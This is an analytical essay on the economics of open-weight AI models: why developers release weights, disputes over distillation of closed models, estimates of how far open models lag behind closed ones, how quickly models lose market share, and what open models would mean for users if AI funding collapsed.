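Meta has changed course the most. It first offered Llama to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights within days. From July 2023 it let businesses use the models unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. In April 2025 Llama 4 disappointed many developers, while DeepSeek and Qwen were drawing attention away from it. Meta then spent heavily on a new research team, and that summer Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. The team's first model, Muse Spark, was available only through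 Meta's own apps and a programming interface. Three months later Meta signed the letter in favour of open weights. A company can sincerely want other people's models to be open while keeping its own closed, since free models are useful to it either way.

OpenAI, by contrast, became a little more open. After DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025 it released the weights of its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence. These were less capable than the models it sold, so it probably lost few customers to them, and it could offer them to people who would otherwise have downloaded a Chinese model.

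### Estimating how much companies count on later gains

Most of the benefits of openness arrive well after the release, if they arrive at all. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) of the University of Florida tried to estimate how much companies rely on these later benefits. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model every month. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks for its weights, licence, data, design and how freely others could adapt and run it. They measured ability with an index of test results, also from 0 to 1.

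Jamison and Yu first estimated what attracts outside developers:

effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × ability.

For a model of median ability (0.17), the effect is strongly positive. It falls to zero at an ability of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the sample, which reach 0.58. This may be because few outsiders have the machines to run or adapt the strongest models, so most rent access whether or not the weights are public.

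The researchers then compared 62 pairs of successive models. Having 100 more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's ability, which is large compared with the average of about 0.25. They controlled for the current model's ability, the next model's size and differences between companies. But the sample includes only five companies, and developers may choose a company because they expect its next model to be good.

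In the last step, Jamison and Yu assumed that each company had chosen the level of openness that was best for its profits. At that level, a little more openness costs exactly as much as it brings in:

extra cost = (a × extra adoption now) + (b × extra ability later).

Here a is the value of an additional user today, and b reflects the value of a better model in the future. Jamison and Yu estimated both from 324 monthly observations. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the cost, so expected later gains must explain why the companies released their models. Alibaba was the only company whose short-term gain was clearly above zero, which makes sense because it can sell cloud computing to new users straight away.

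The "must" in this argument depends on the assumption that companies were choosing the most profitable level of openness. Jamison and Yu inferred the dollar costs from the companies' choices rather than observing them. They began by setting a at 2.5, but the last step estimated it at only 0.03, and when they repeated the procedure with the new value, the results did not converge. The equation also has no separate term for other motives. If Meta released Llama to hurt OpenAI, or a Chinese company released a model to please officials, the method could count that motive as an expected gain from better models. "Less than half" could therefore be far off, although it is easy to believe that the companies were giving up money in the short term.

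### When openness helps a company keep its customers

Jamison and Yu study what a developer learns from its users, while Xu and colleagues (first posted October 2025, revised November 2026) study what the customer learns. The customer is a business that builds a product on someone else's model. Their analysis covers two periods. In the first, an established developer is the only supplier, and it chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the customer decides whether to switch.

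Openness here is a matter of degree and covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. It makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But it also makes the model easier to leave, because the customer can reuse some of the published tools and settings with the rival's model. The longer the customer works with one model, the harder it is to leave, because what the customer learns about that model's strengths and faults doesn't help with another.

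In the second period, adapting a model to quality Q costs the customer

- cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] if it stays, and
- cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)] if it switches,

where c is a constant, Q₁ is how much the customer adapted and used the first model, and k is how much that experience helps. The developer's openness in the first period is η₁, and both developers choose the same openness, η₂, in the second. Since the two fees are also the same by then, the customer stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁. In other words, it stays if its experience saves it as much as the published material would save it with the rival.

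The developer has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it is fully open, charges the high fee, and accepts that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to make the customer stay. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model more and gains more experience. The developer can then be more open than under Defend without losing the customer, though still not fully open.

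Xu and colleagues give a set of illustrative numbers in which openness can go up to 1.5. These produce the following results.

| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | Fee | First-period openness | The customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | stays |

Developers are most open when they have given up on keeping customers. Their openness drops sharply once customers become worth keeping, and recovers when experience matters so much that customers will stay anyway. A company could therefore become more closed and then more open again as its products change, even if its principles don't.

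We cannot use the model to identify which strategy a real company is following. Alibaba's cheap and fairly open Qwen looks like an example of Dominate, but it could also be cheap because Alibaba wants to fill its data centres. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two AI models are equally capable, so they leave out the most obvious reason for a leading developer to stay closed, which is that nobody else has anything as good.

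### How much open models owe to closed ones

Late entrants can also afford to give models away because they avoid some of the development costs by using published research and distillation.

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to all the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "blue" 70% and "grey" 20% after "the sky is", the student learns more than it would from seeing just the word "blue". Closed services mostly return only text, so a competitor has to collect many questions and answers and train its model to produce similar answers. It can also have the teacher mark the student's work, and reward the student for high marks. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, and they also distil each other's. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's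 models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer commercially in China. It attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the internet addresses and account records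 that Anthropic used to trace the earlier campaigns, and Anthropic competes with all four companies.

Even if the numbers are right, we can't tell from them how much the companies gained. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. Exchanges in which Claude carries out a long task could be many times longer, but distillation on this scale clearly does not replace the main part of training. It could still make a big difference in the last stage, where a small amount of excellent data can improve a model a lot.

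Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Sokhansanj replies that nobody has measured this. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the first three companies, yet it makes some of China's best models. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open models have kept up but is becoming less important. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding success, as DeepSeek did with R1, and this method relies more on the model's own attempts than on another model's answers.

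A teacher model is still useful in that kind of training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that distillers also use closed models to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A closed model is less necessary for problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and more useful where someone has to judge quality. If the leading closed developers stopped investing, open developers would keep the answers they had already collected and could use one another's models as teachers. But they would lose a source of better answers than their own models can produce, so they would probably improve more slowly. Nobody knows how much more slowly, because no experiment has compared a leading open model with a version trained without any help from closed ones.

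### The accusation against Kimi K3

This dispute became a diplomatic one in July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model. He also said the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) notes that Kratsios did not present evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into Kimi K3.

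Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically in a post that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15 (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other researchers called the accusation political and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's answers. China also rejected the accusation, insisting that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

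Nobody could train so large a model from scratch in fifteen days, but that does not rule out distillation. Forlini reports that the US government had effectively forced Fable 5 off the market in June, so the model must have been available before July 1. Distillation can also happen at the very end of training, and Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models before then. The public evidence is too thin to show whether Moonshot used Fable 5. The earlier accusation about 3.4 million exchanges is at least more specific.

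In September Anthropic made a different claim, that Chinese laboratories had been passing their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). If that is true, some customers were judging an open model by answers from a closed one, and anyone who downloaded the weights would have got a worse model.

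### What closed developers have done about it

Companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Anthropic has built programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of similar requests from linked accounts, and it shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had often used these accounts to get access, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Some of these measures also hinder honest users, since a researcher studying how a model reasons needs the same information as a distiller.

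The law protects closed developers against distillation less than the word "theft" suggests. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not protect a model's answers, that distillation does not copy a patented method, and that a company can hardly claim as a trade secret something it sells to anyone with an account. Using false identities to get around a ban, however, may break American computer-crime law. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that Anthropic has asked the government for help because current export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. A House of Representatives committee approved a bill on the subject in April 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open models but wants the government to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones.

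Critics see these requests as an attempt to keep competitors down. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry researcher Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of denying others the means it used to get ahead. Sokhansanj supports action against fake accounts but worries that a new right to stop others from learning from a model's answers would let closed developers give less back while they continue to train on other people's writing and use published research and open-source software.

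### Which motives last

A late entrant that catches up has more to lose by publishing its weights, because customers are now willing to pay for its service and other companies can use the weights to sell the same thing for less. Jamison and Yu found that openness declined as models came closer to the frontier. Moonshot has so far kept releasing its best-known models, even though Forlini describes Kimi K3 as a rival to the best American ones. But Moonshot's licence sets conditions for large hosting companies that let it publish the weights and still collect some of the revenue. More companies may adopt similar terms as their models improve.

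Meta's history does not fit this pattern neatly, because it withheld its weights after it had fallen behind. The money it had spent on its new team may be part of the reason, since a company that has spent billions to catch up wants a model its rivals cannot download. Meta's decision also shows that selling a complement to AI does not guarantee openness, since Meta was still an advertising company in 2026 and could still have gained from making AI cheap.

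Nvidia's motive should last longer, because it earns money from chips no matter who has the best model. Its main difficulty at the frontier would be that a free model as good as OpenAI's would take business from its own chip customers. A government's support is harder to predict. Giving away a more capable model gains a country more influence, but its military and security services may also be keener to keep that model at home.

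A shortage of money can make a company stop releasing model weights even if the technology hasn't changed. Suppose a release costs a company $100 million in lost sales, brings in $40 million immediately and should bring in another $80 million two years later. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the later gain is worth $66 million today, and the release pays for itself. In a crash, they might want 50%, which would reduce the later gain's value today to $36 million. The company would then do better to keep the weights and sell access.

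Young companies that depend on investors, such as Moonshot and Thinking Machines, would be affected first. If one went bankrupt, its creditors would normally want to sell any unreleased weights to the highest bidder, who might or might not publish them. Alibaba could continue for longer on income from its other businesses. Nvidia also has plenty of income, but much of it comes from the same boom, and it would have less reason to support open models if it had fewer chips to sell. Ai2 would still want to publish everything but would need someone to replace Nvidia's share of its funding.

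## How good open models are, and how long they would stay useful without new money

If all of these backers pulled out at once, people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Their value would depend on how good the models were when the funding stopped and how quickly they became less useful.

### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of quality is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. To calculate it, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the day its weights came out and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By the same method, the lag was 71 days for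 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026.

An open model's lag grows each day after its release until a better open model comes out. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed since its release without a better one. The average lag over every day of the year is therefore longer than the average over release days.

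Epoch AI calculates averages of this kind with its own index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and a gap of 7 index points. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. For that estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The two lag estimates are too close, and the first too uncertain, to show that open models were falling further behind.

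The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If it had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four. The gap in points also suggests that four months understates the lag. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

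A lag of a few months can matter a good deal when models improve quickly. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. If the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, that lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Someone who wants to leave a model working alone all day would probably notice the difference, though someone whose tasks take an hour might not.

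### Why the estimates differ

Earlier in 2026, open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months across nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months across eight private ones. Both lags measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. Questions from public benchmarks end up in the web text that developers use for training, and developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks avoid most of this by keeping their questions secret.

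Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use copies of the model hosted by other companies. Faults in how those companies run the model can lower its score. Closed developers had also seen part of the material in some of the private tests. Both problems would make the lag look longer than it is.

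In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon had an interest in this comparison, because Ergo came first among the open models with 65.4, and its developers presumably know what Amazon's work looks like. But neither K3.1 Pro nor Opus 5.5 is Amazon's model, and the gap between them shifted by more than thirty points from one test to the other, which is hard to dismiss. On the same private tasks, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about six and a half months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

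Closed laboratories also have models that the public cannot use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that the more recent delay between Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable was 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February. Adding 114 days to K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would put it about seven months behind the best model inside a closed laboratory. But this calculation is unfair to open developers, who also need time to prepare a finished model for release.

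The lag also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. This is longer than the average lag for open models, partly because Meta's Llama was the best open model for some of that time.

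### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think open models catch up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because a test stops distinguishing between models once most do well on it. At the start of an era, a closed laboratory makes an advance and the gap opens. Other developers then work out how the laboratory did it. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1, an open model needed about 8.5 months to match the first closed one. In the current era of models that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

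Three eras are very few to infer a trend from, and drawing their boundaries differently would change the numbers. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

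A failed forecast is another reason to be cautious about trends. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

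Open models seem to be roughly three to six months behind the best public models on familiar kinds of work, and further behind on unfamiliar work. If funding crashed, the public would therefore still have models close to the best that were available less than a year before the crash.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

A model's weights do not wear out, so running them the same way in ten years will produce the same answers as today. But a model can still lose its commercial value because customers move to something better. Economists call this economic depreciation, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures it for AI models.

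Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers can switch models by changing one line of text. The economists used archived copies of the site and its own data service to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. They tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue, starting four weeks after it appeared to give customers time to try it.

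For the 62 versions near the frontier when they appeared, the natural logarithm of the revenue share fell by an average of 0.070 a week. After t weeks, the remaining fraction of the original share is therefore

e^(−0.070 × t).

After one week this is 0.932, so the version has lost 6.8% of its share. It has lost half after about ten weeks, since ln 2 / 0.070 = 9.9. After 52 weeks the exponent is −3.64 and only 2.6% remains. In Zhang and colleagues' headline figures, the median frontier version lost half its share in twelve weeks and 96% in a year. This decline is slightly slower because the figures also draw on other ways of measuring it.

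These are shares of a fast-growing market. Among the frontier versions still on sale after a year, the typical share had shrunk to about a twelfth of its starting level, but the market had grown about twelvefold, so the median version's revenue was only 8% lower. However, OpenRouter grew faster than the AI industry as a whole. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

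OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Most are software developers, and none are large companies with negotiated contracts. The speed of the decline depended on what people used the models for. A frontier version's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play took 29 weeks. Its share of translation did not measurably decline in the first year, although this may be partly because translators were slow to adopt new versions.

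To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used older versions with unchanged prices as a baseline. They assumed that the appeal of these versions was no longer changing, so any fall in their combined share reflected the arrival of better alternatives. On this basis, newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one company, and price changes explained almost none of the loss. The rivals' part drops to 53% if the baseline includes only versions at least a year old, rather than at least 26 weeks old.

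Zhang and colleagues also found that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stop serving a version of a closed model after a median of 16 months. By then few people on OpenRouter still want it, but those who do have to switch to another model.

### What a halt in funding would change

If better rivals cause most of the loss, a model should keep its value longer when rivals stop improving. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for this:

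yearly loss = sensitivity × rivals' share × rivals' progress.

The loss is again measured in natural logarithms. Sensitivity describes how strongly customers respond to ability, and the economists estimate it at 2.74. Rivals' ability rose by 1.03 a year, in units of the typical spread in ability between models. The table applies the formula to a typical frontier version, which had about 1.6% of the market. The economists calculated the first and third rows, and the other two are extrapolations.

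| What happens to progress | Yearly loss | Share lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All rivals continue as before | 2.8 | 94% |
| All rivals improve half as fast | 1.4 | 75% |
| Closed developers stop, but open models improve as before | 0.5 | about 40% |
| Everyone stops | 0 | none |

If progress slowed to half its speed, a model version would still lose three quarters of its share in a year. A mild downturn would therefore not keep existing models in use for long, but a near-complete halt in progress would.

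We can't test this prediction directly, because a halt has never happened. Zhang and colleagues found only 310 cases in which a version went four weeks without a new comparable rival. The version's share fell almost as fast in those weeks as in others, which seems to contradict the idea that rivals cause the loss. The economists argue that customers take weeks to switch, so a quiet month still shows the effects of earlier releases. Some indirect evidence supports them, because the formula predicted fairly well how much faster models lose share in programming than in most other uses, without being adjusted to fit those results. But predicting differences between busy markets is easier than predicting what would happen in a market with no new products.

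A halt would also slow the fall in prices that users have come to expect. The price of a given level of ability has been falling by about 71% a year, nearly all of it because of new models, since developers rarely cut the price of old ones. Without new models, prices would fall only as chips and the software that runs models became cheaper.

Market share is a poor measure of what the public would have. A model that translates letters well enough for a hospital is just as useful to the hospital after its share of OpenRouter has collapsed. The capability lag, measured in days, would also mislead if development halted. If all development had stopped on December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro would have stayed at 337 and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368, but the lag would have grown from 93 days to more than 800 after two years.

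### What would go out of date anyway

The models would become outdated as the world changed. A model trained in 2026 would lack information about laws, medicines or programming tools introduced in 2028. Users can partly fix this by connecting the model to a search engine or pasting in new documents, but it may misinterpret material that depends on other information missing from its training data.

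Further training can add new knowledge with fairly little computing. The computing needed rises with the amount of text, so adding 10 billion tokens to a model first trained on 10 trillion takes about a thousandth of the original computing. A model trained only on new text tends to lose some of its old abilities, so developers mix in some of the old text. That text is public for fully open models such as Olmo, but people updating most other open-weight models would have to find a substitute.

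Security would also need continuing work. Attackers find new ways to trick a model into leaking data or misusing the tools it controls, as well as flaws in the programs that run it. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for all its customers at once, but with an open model, someone has to write the fix and everyone who runs a copy must install it. Volunteers and companies maintain much of this software today, but some of those companies depend on the AI boom.

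The best open models also need expensive machines. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computing to about a twentieth. All the weights still have to be kept in fast memory. TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, lists files from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on how precisely they store each number. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold the smallest version, with almost no room left for the text being processed. The largest version would need 28 of these chips.

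Most organisations would therefore rent a large model from a hosting company rather than run it themselves. That could work well after a crash, because the host would not have to recover the cost of training and could buy chips cheaply from bankrupt firms. But it would still need enough customers to keep the machines busy, and it would eventually run out of working chips if nobody was replacing them. Models small enough for a laptop would be much less exposed to this problem, but also less capable.

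### Railways, fibre and Linux

Optimists about a crash often draw on the economist Carlota Perez, whose 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* compares the booms in canals, railways, electricity, cars and computing. She argues that speculation pays for infrastructure that cautious investors would not have built, and that other people put it to use for a long time after the bubble bursts. The economist and investor William Janeway calls such episodes "productive bubbles". DeLong's *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* quotes a November 2025 essay in which Janeway notes that the companies behind the infrastructure went bust, "yet no one tore up the railroad tracks".

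*The Benefits of Bubbles*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, applies the theory to AI. Like Doctorow, Thompson begins with the fibre that bankrupt telecoms companies left behind. Following the writers Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, he argues that bubbles also leave knowledge, because so many people work on related problems at once. During the dot-com boom, well-funded start-ups ran their websites on expensive servers from Sun Microsystems. Google instead built its whole system on cheap ordinary computers and the free operating system Linux, an approach that made much larger internet services affordable.

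Hobart and Huber distinguish useful bubbles from harmful ones, such as the American housing bubble of the 2000s. This is much easier once we know what each bubble left behind, so we risk choosing our examples after the fact. We learn more by comparing each thing that AI money buys with the railway tracks and the fibre.

Model weights last even better than railway tracks, since they do not wear out and cost almost nothing to copy. But models, unlike railway lines, are easy to replace as long as someone is training better ones. Engineers could make old fibre-optic cables carry far more data by improving the equipment at each end. Better software and further training can improve an old model too, but probably not nearly as much.

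Papers and code fit the optimists' story best. A published training method needs no electricity or maintenance, and it makes every later model cheaper to develop. The free programs that people use to train and run models are the closest match for Linux, because many contributors can repair and extend them a little at a time. A set of weights is more like an old release of an operating system. People can still run it, but somebody has to produce a new release to improve on it.

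The comparison mostly fails for chips, as Nesta also pointed out. Thompson notes that most large cloud companies write off their chips over five years, and suspects that even this may be too long. A slowdown might extend their useful life, since companies often discard working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity, but chips also break.

Power supply looks like the part of the boom most similar to a railway. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company's sites and power infrastructure would last 15 to 20 years. Thompson thinks new electricity supply could justify the bubble even if nothing else did, especially if bankruptcies wiped out the cost of building it. Only some of the new power would help open models, because factories and households would bid for it too.

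**Trained people.** Skilled workers keep what they know when an employer fails, and many would take it to other industries. Their knowledge probably stays useful longer than the models they built. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead from its accumulated know-how shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, while a single version's share of revenue shrinks by 96%. Much of the shrinking lead is not a loss to the public, because it shrinks as other developers learn to do the same things.

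### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

A recent fall in technology share prices was a small test of the optimists' argument. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell by 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reports that an index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

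Open releases did not visibly slow. Mistral published its Large 4 model in October, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro the day before the Nasdaq's big fall, and Amazon published Ergo on December 1. K3.1 Pro was also closer to the frontier at its release than Kimi K3 had been in July. At Ergo's launch, Amazon compared it with six other open-weight models, including Muse Spark Open, so Meta appears to have resumed publishing weights after withholding those of the original Muse Spark in April.

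This is weak evidence about a real crash. The developers had already paid for most or all of the training before shares fell, so cancelling a release would have saved them almost nothing. Cloutier and colleagues describe delays of roughly four to seven months between training and release, so cuts made in November would probably start to affect releases in spring 2027. Share prices are also only loosely connected to budgets. Amazon can pay for a model out of its other income even when its shares are falling, while a start-up that needs to raise money every year cannot.

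### Who would pay for the next open model

Selling access to a model would rarely be enough to cover its development cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% profit margin, a version can pay for itself only if its annual sales rate reaches 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. A version that cost $100 million would need sales running at roughly $260 million to $310 million a year. Open-weight developers have an even harder task because other hosts can sell the same model. Open and closed developers can both spread the cost over several versions built from the same research, but they need investors willing to wait.

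Companies that sell something else alongside the model are better placed to keep publishing weights. Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the model's fastest mode runs on Amazon's own chips. That gives Amazon a reason to keep publishing weights as long as it has spare capacity to rent out. But it may also limit how useful the model is to others. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily companies could initially run Ergo on their own equipment, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

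Chinese developers might also keep releasing open models. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a crash in which American companies raise their prices and retreat to premium customers and defence contracts. In that scenario, state investment, subsidies and private money let Chinese developers continue to offer cheap open models, which much of the world adopts. The article's premise that language models had reached a plateau has turned out to be wrong, but its argument about funding does not depend on it. However, the article treats Chinese developers as more alike than they are. State funds have invested in Z.ai, while Moonshot relies on private investors, who could stop investing in a crash.

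Governments and charities could keep a more modest effort going. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. V3's final training run cost DeepSeek $5.6 million, so at the same price per operation, Kimi K2.5's would have cost about $10 million. The research, failed experiments and salaries behind such a model cost perhaps ten or twenty times as much. A medium-sized country or a group of universities could afford even $200 million. The Swiss consortium has already shown that a public body can train and publish a model on public supercomputers, though not one at the frontier.

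A public project of this size could replace an ageing model with one that had more current knowledge and fewer faults. Making a much better model would be harder. Kimi K3 is about two and a half times as large as Ergo, and advances in training methods have come from laboratories that can afford to try many ideas and discard most of them. The project would also have no new closed models to distil. But it would start with everything published before the crash, and it might be able to hire some of the people who had done the unpublished work.

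## Who gains from open models, and what that does to the incentive to invest

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over the price of using its model, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. If one seller charges $1 for work that costs 20 cents to run, another can take its customers by charging 90 cents, and the price keeps falling until it is close to the running cost. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted sixteen companies selling access to DeepSeek's V3 on the OpenRouter marketplace, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Five companies sold access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all five charged the same price, so Anthropic had probably set it.

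The developer of an open model faces this competition too. Zhang and colleagues found that the cheapest outside host of a model's weights typically charged 73% less than the model's developer. Part of the price difference may reflect lower quality, since a host can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which can make the answers worse.

### What users could save by switching

Nagle and Yue collected daily usage and prices from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them with test scores. Open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of PhD-level science questions, and between 83% and 97% as high on three other tests. But closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million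 through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, brought in $76,000.

Even among models with similar prices and scores, open ones had 63% to 88% less usage than closed ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

To estimate the missed savings, the economists checked, for each closed model in each week from June to August, whether an open model scored higher and cost less. When one did, they calculated the savings from moving all of the closed model's usage to it. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, answered 75% of the science questions correctly and cost 18 cents per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67% right and cost $2.00, yet it was used far more. Moving a million tokens from GPT-4.1 to Qwen would have saved $1.82.

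Total spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how the economists chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so they applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, which they derived from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. This gives $24.8 billion in unrealised savings. Other estimates of the market's size and of the percentage saved give between $20 billion and $48 billion.

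### What users would lose without open models

Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to move to the cheapest closed model at least as good, spending would rise by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, or 1% to 3.5% of the market's revenue. That increase is at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

The estimates differ so much partly because open models had only about 4% of the revenue, so their users were spending little to begin with. Those users could also have moved to cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. On these figures, their bills would have risen by roughly 25% to 85%, even though the average closed model, pulled up by the expensive ones, cost eight times as much as the average open one. Cheap closed models also account for some of the larger estimate, because many customers of expensive closed models could have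 saved money by moving to a newer closed one.

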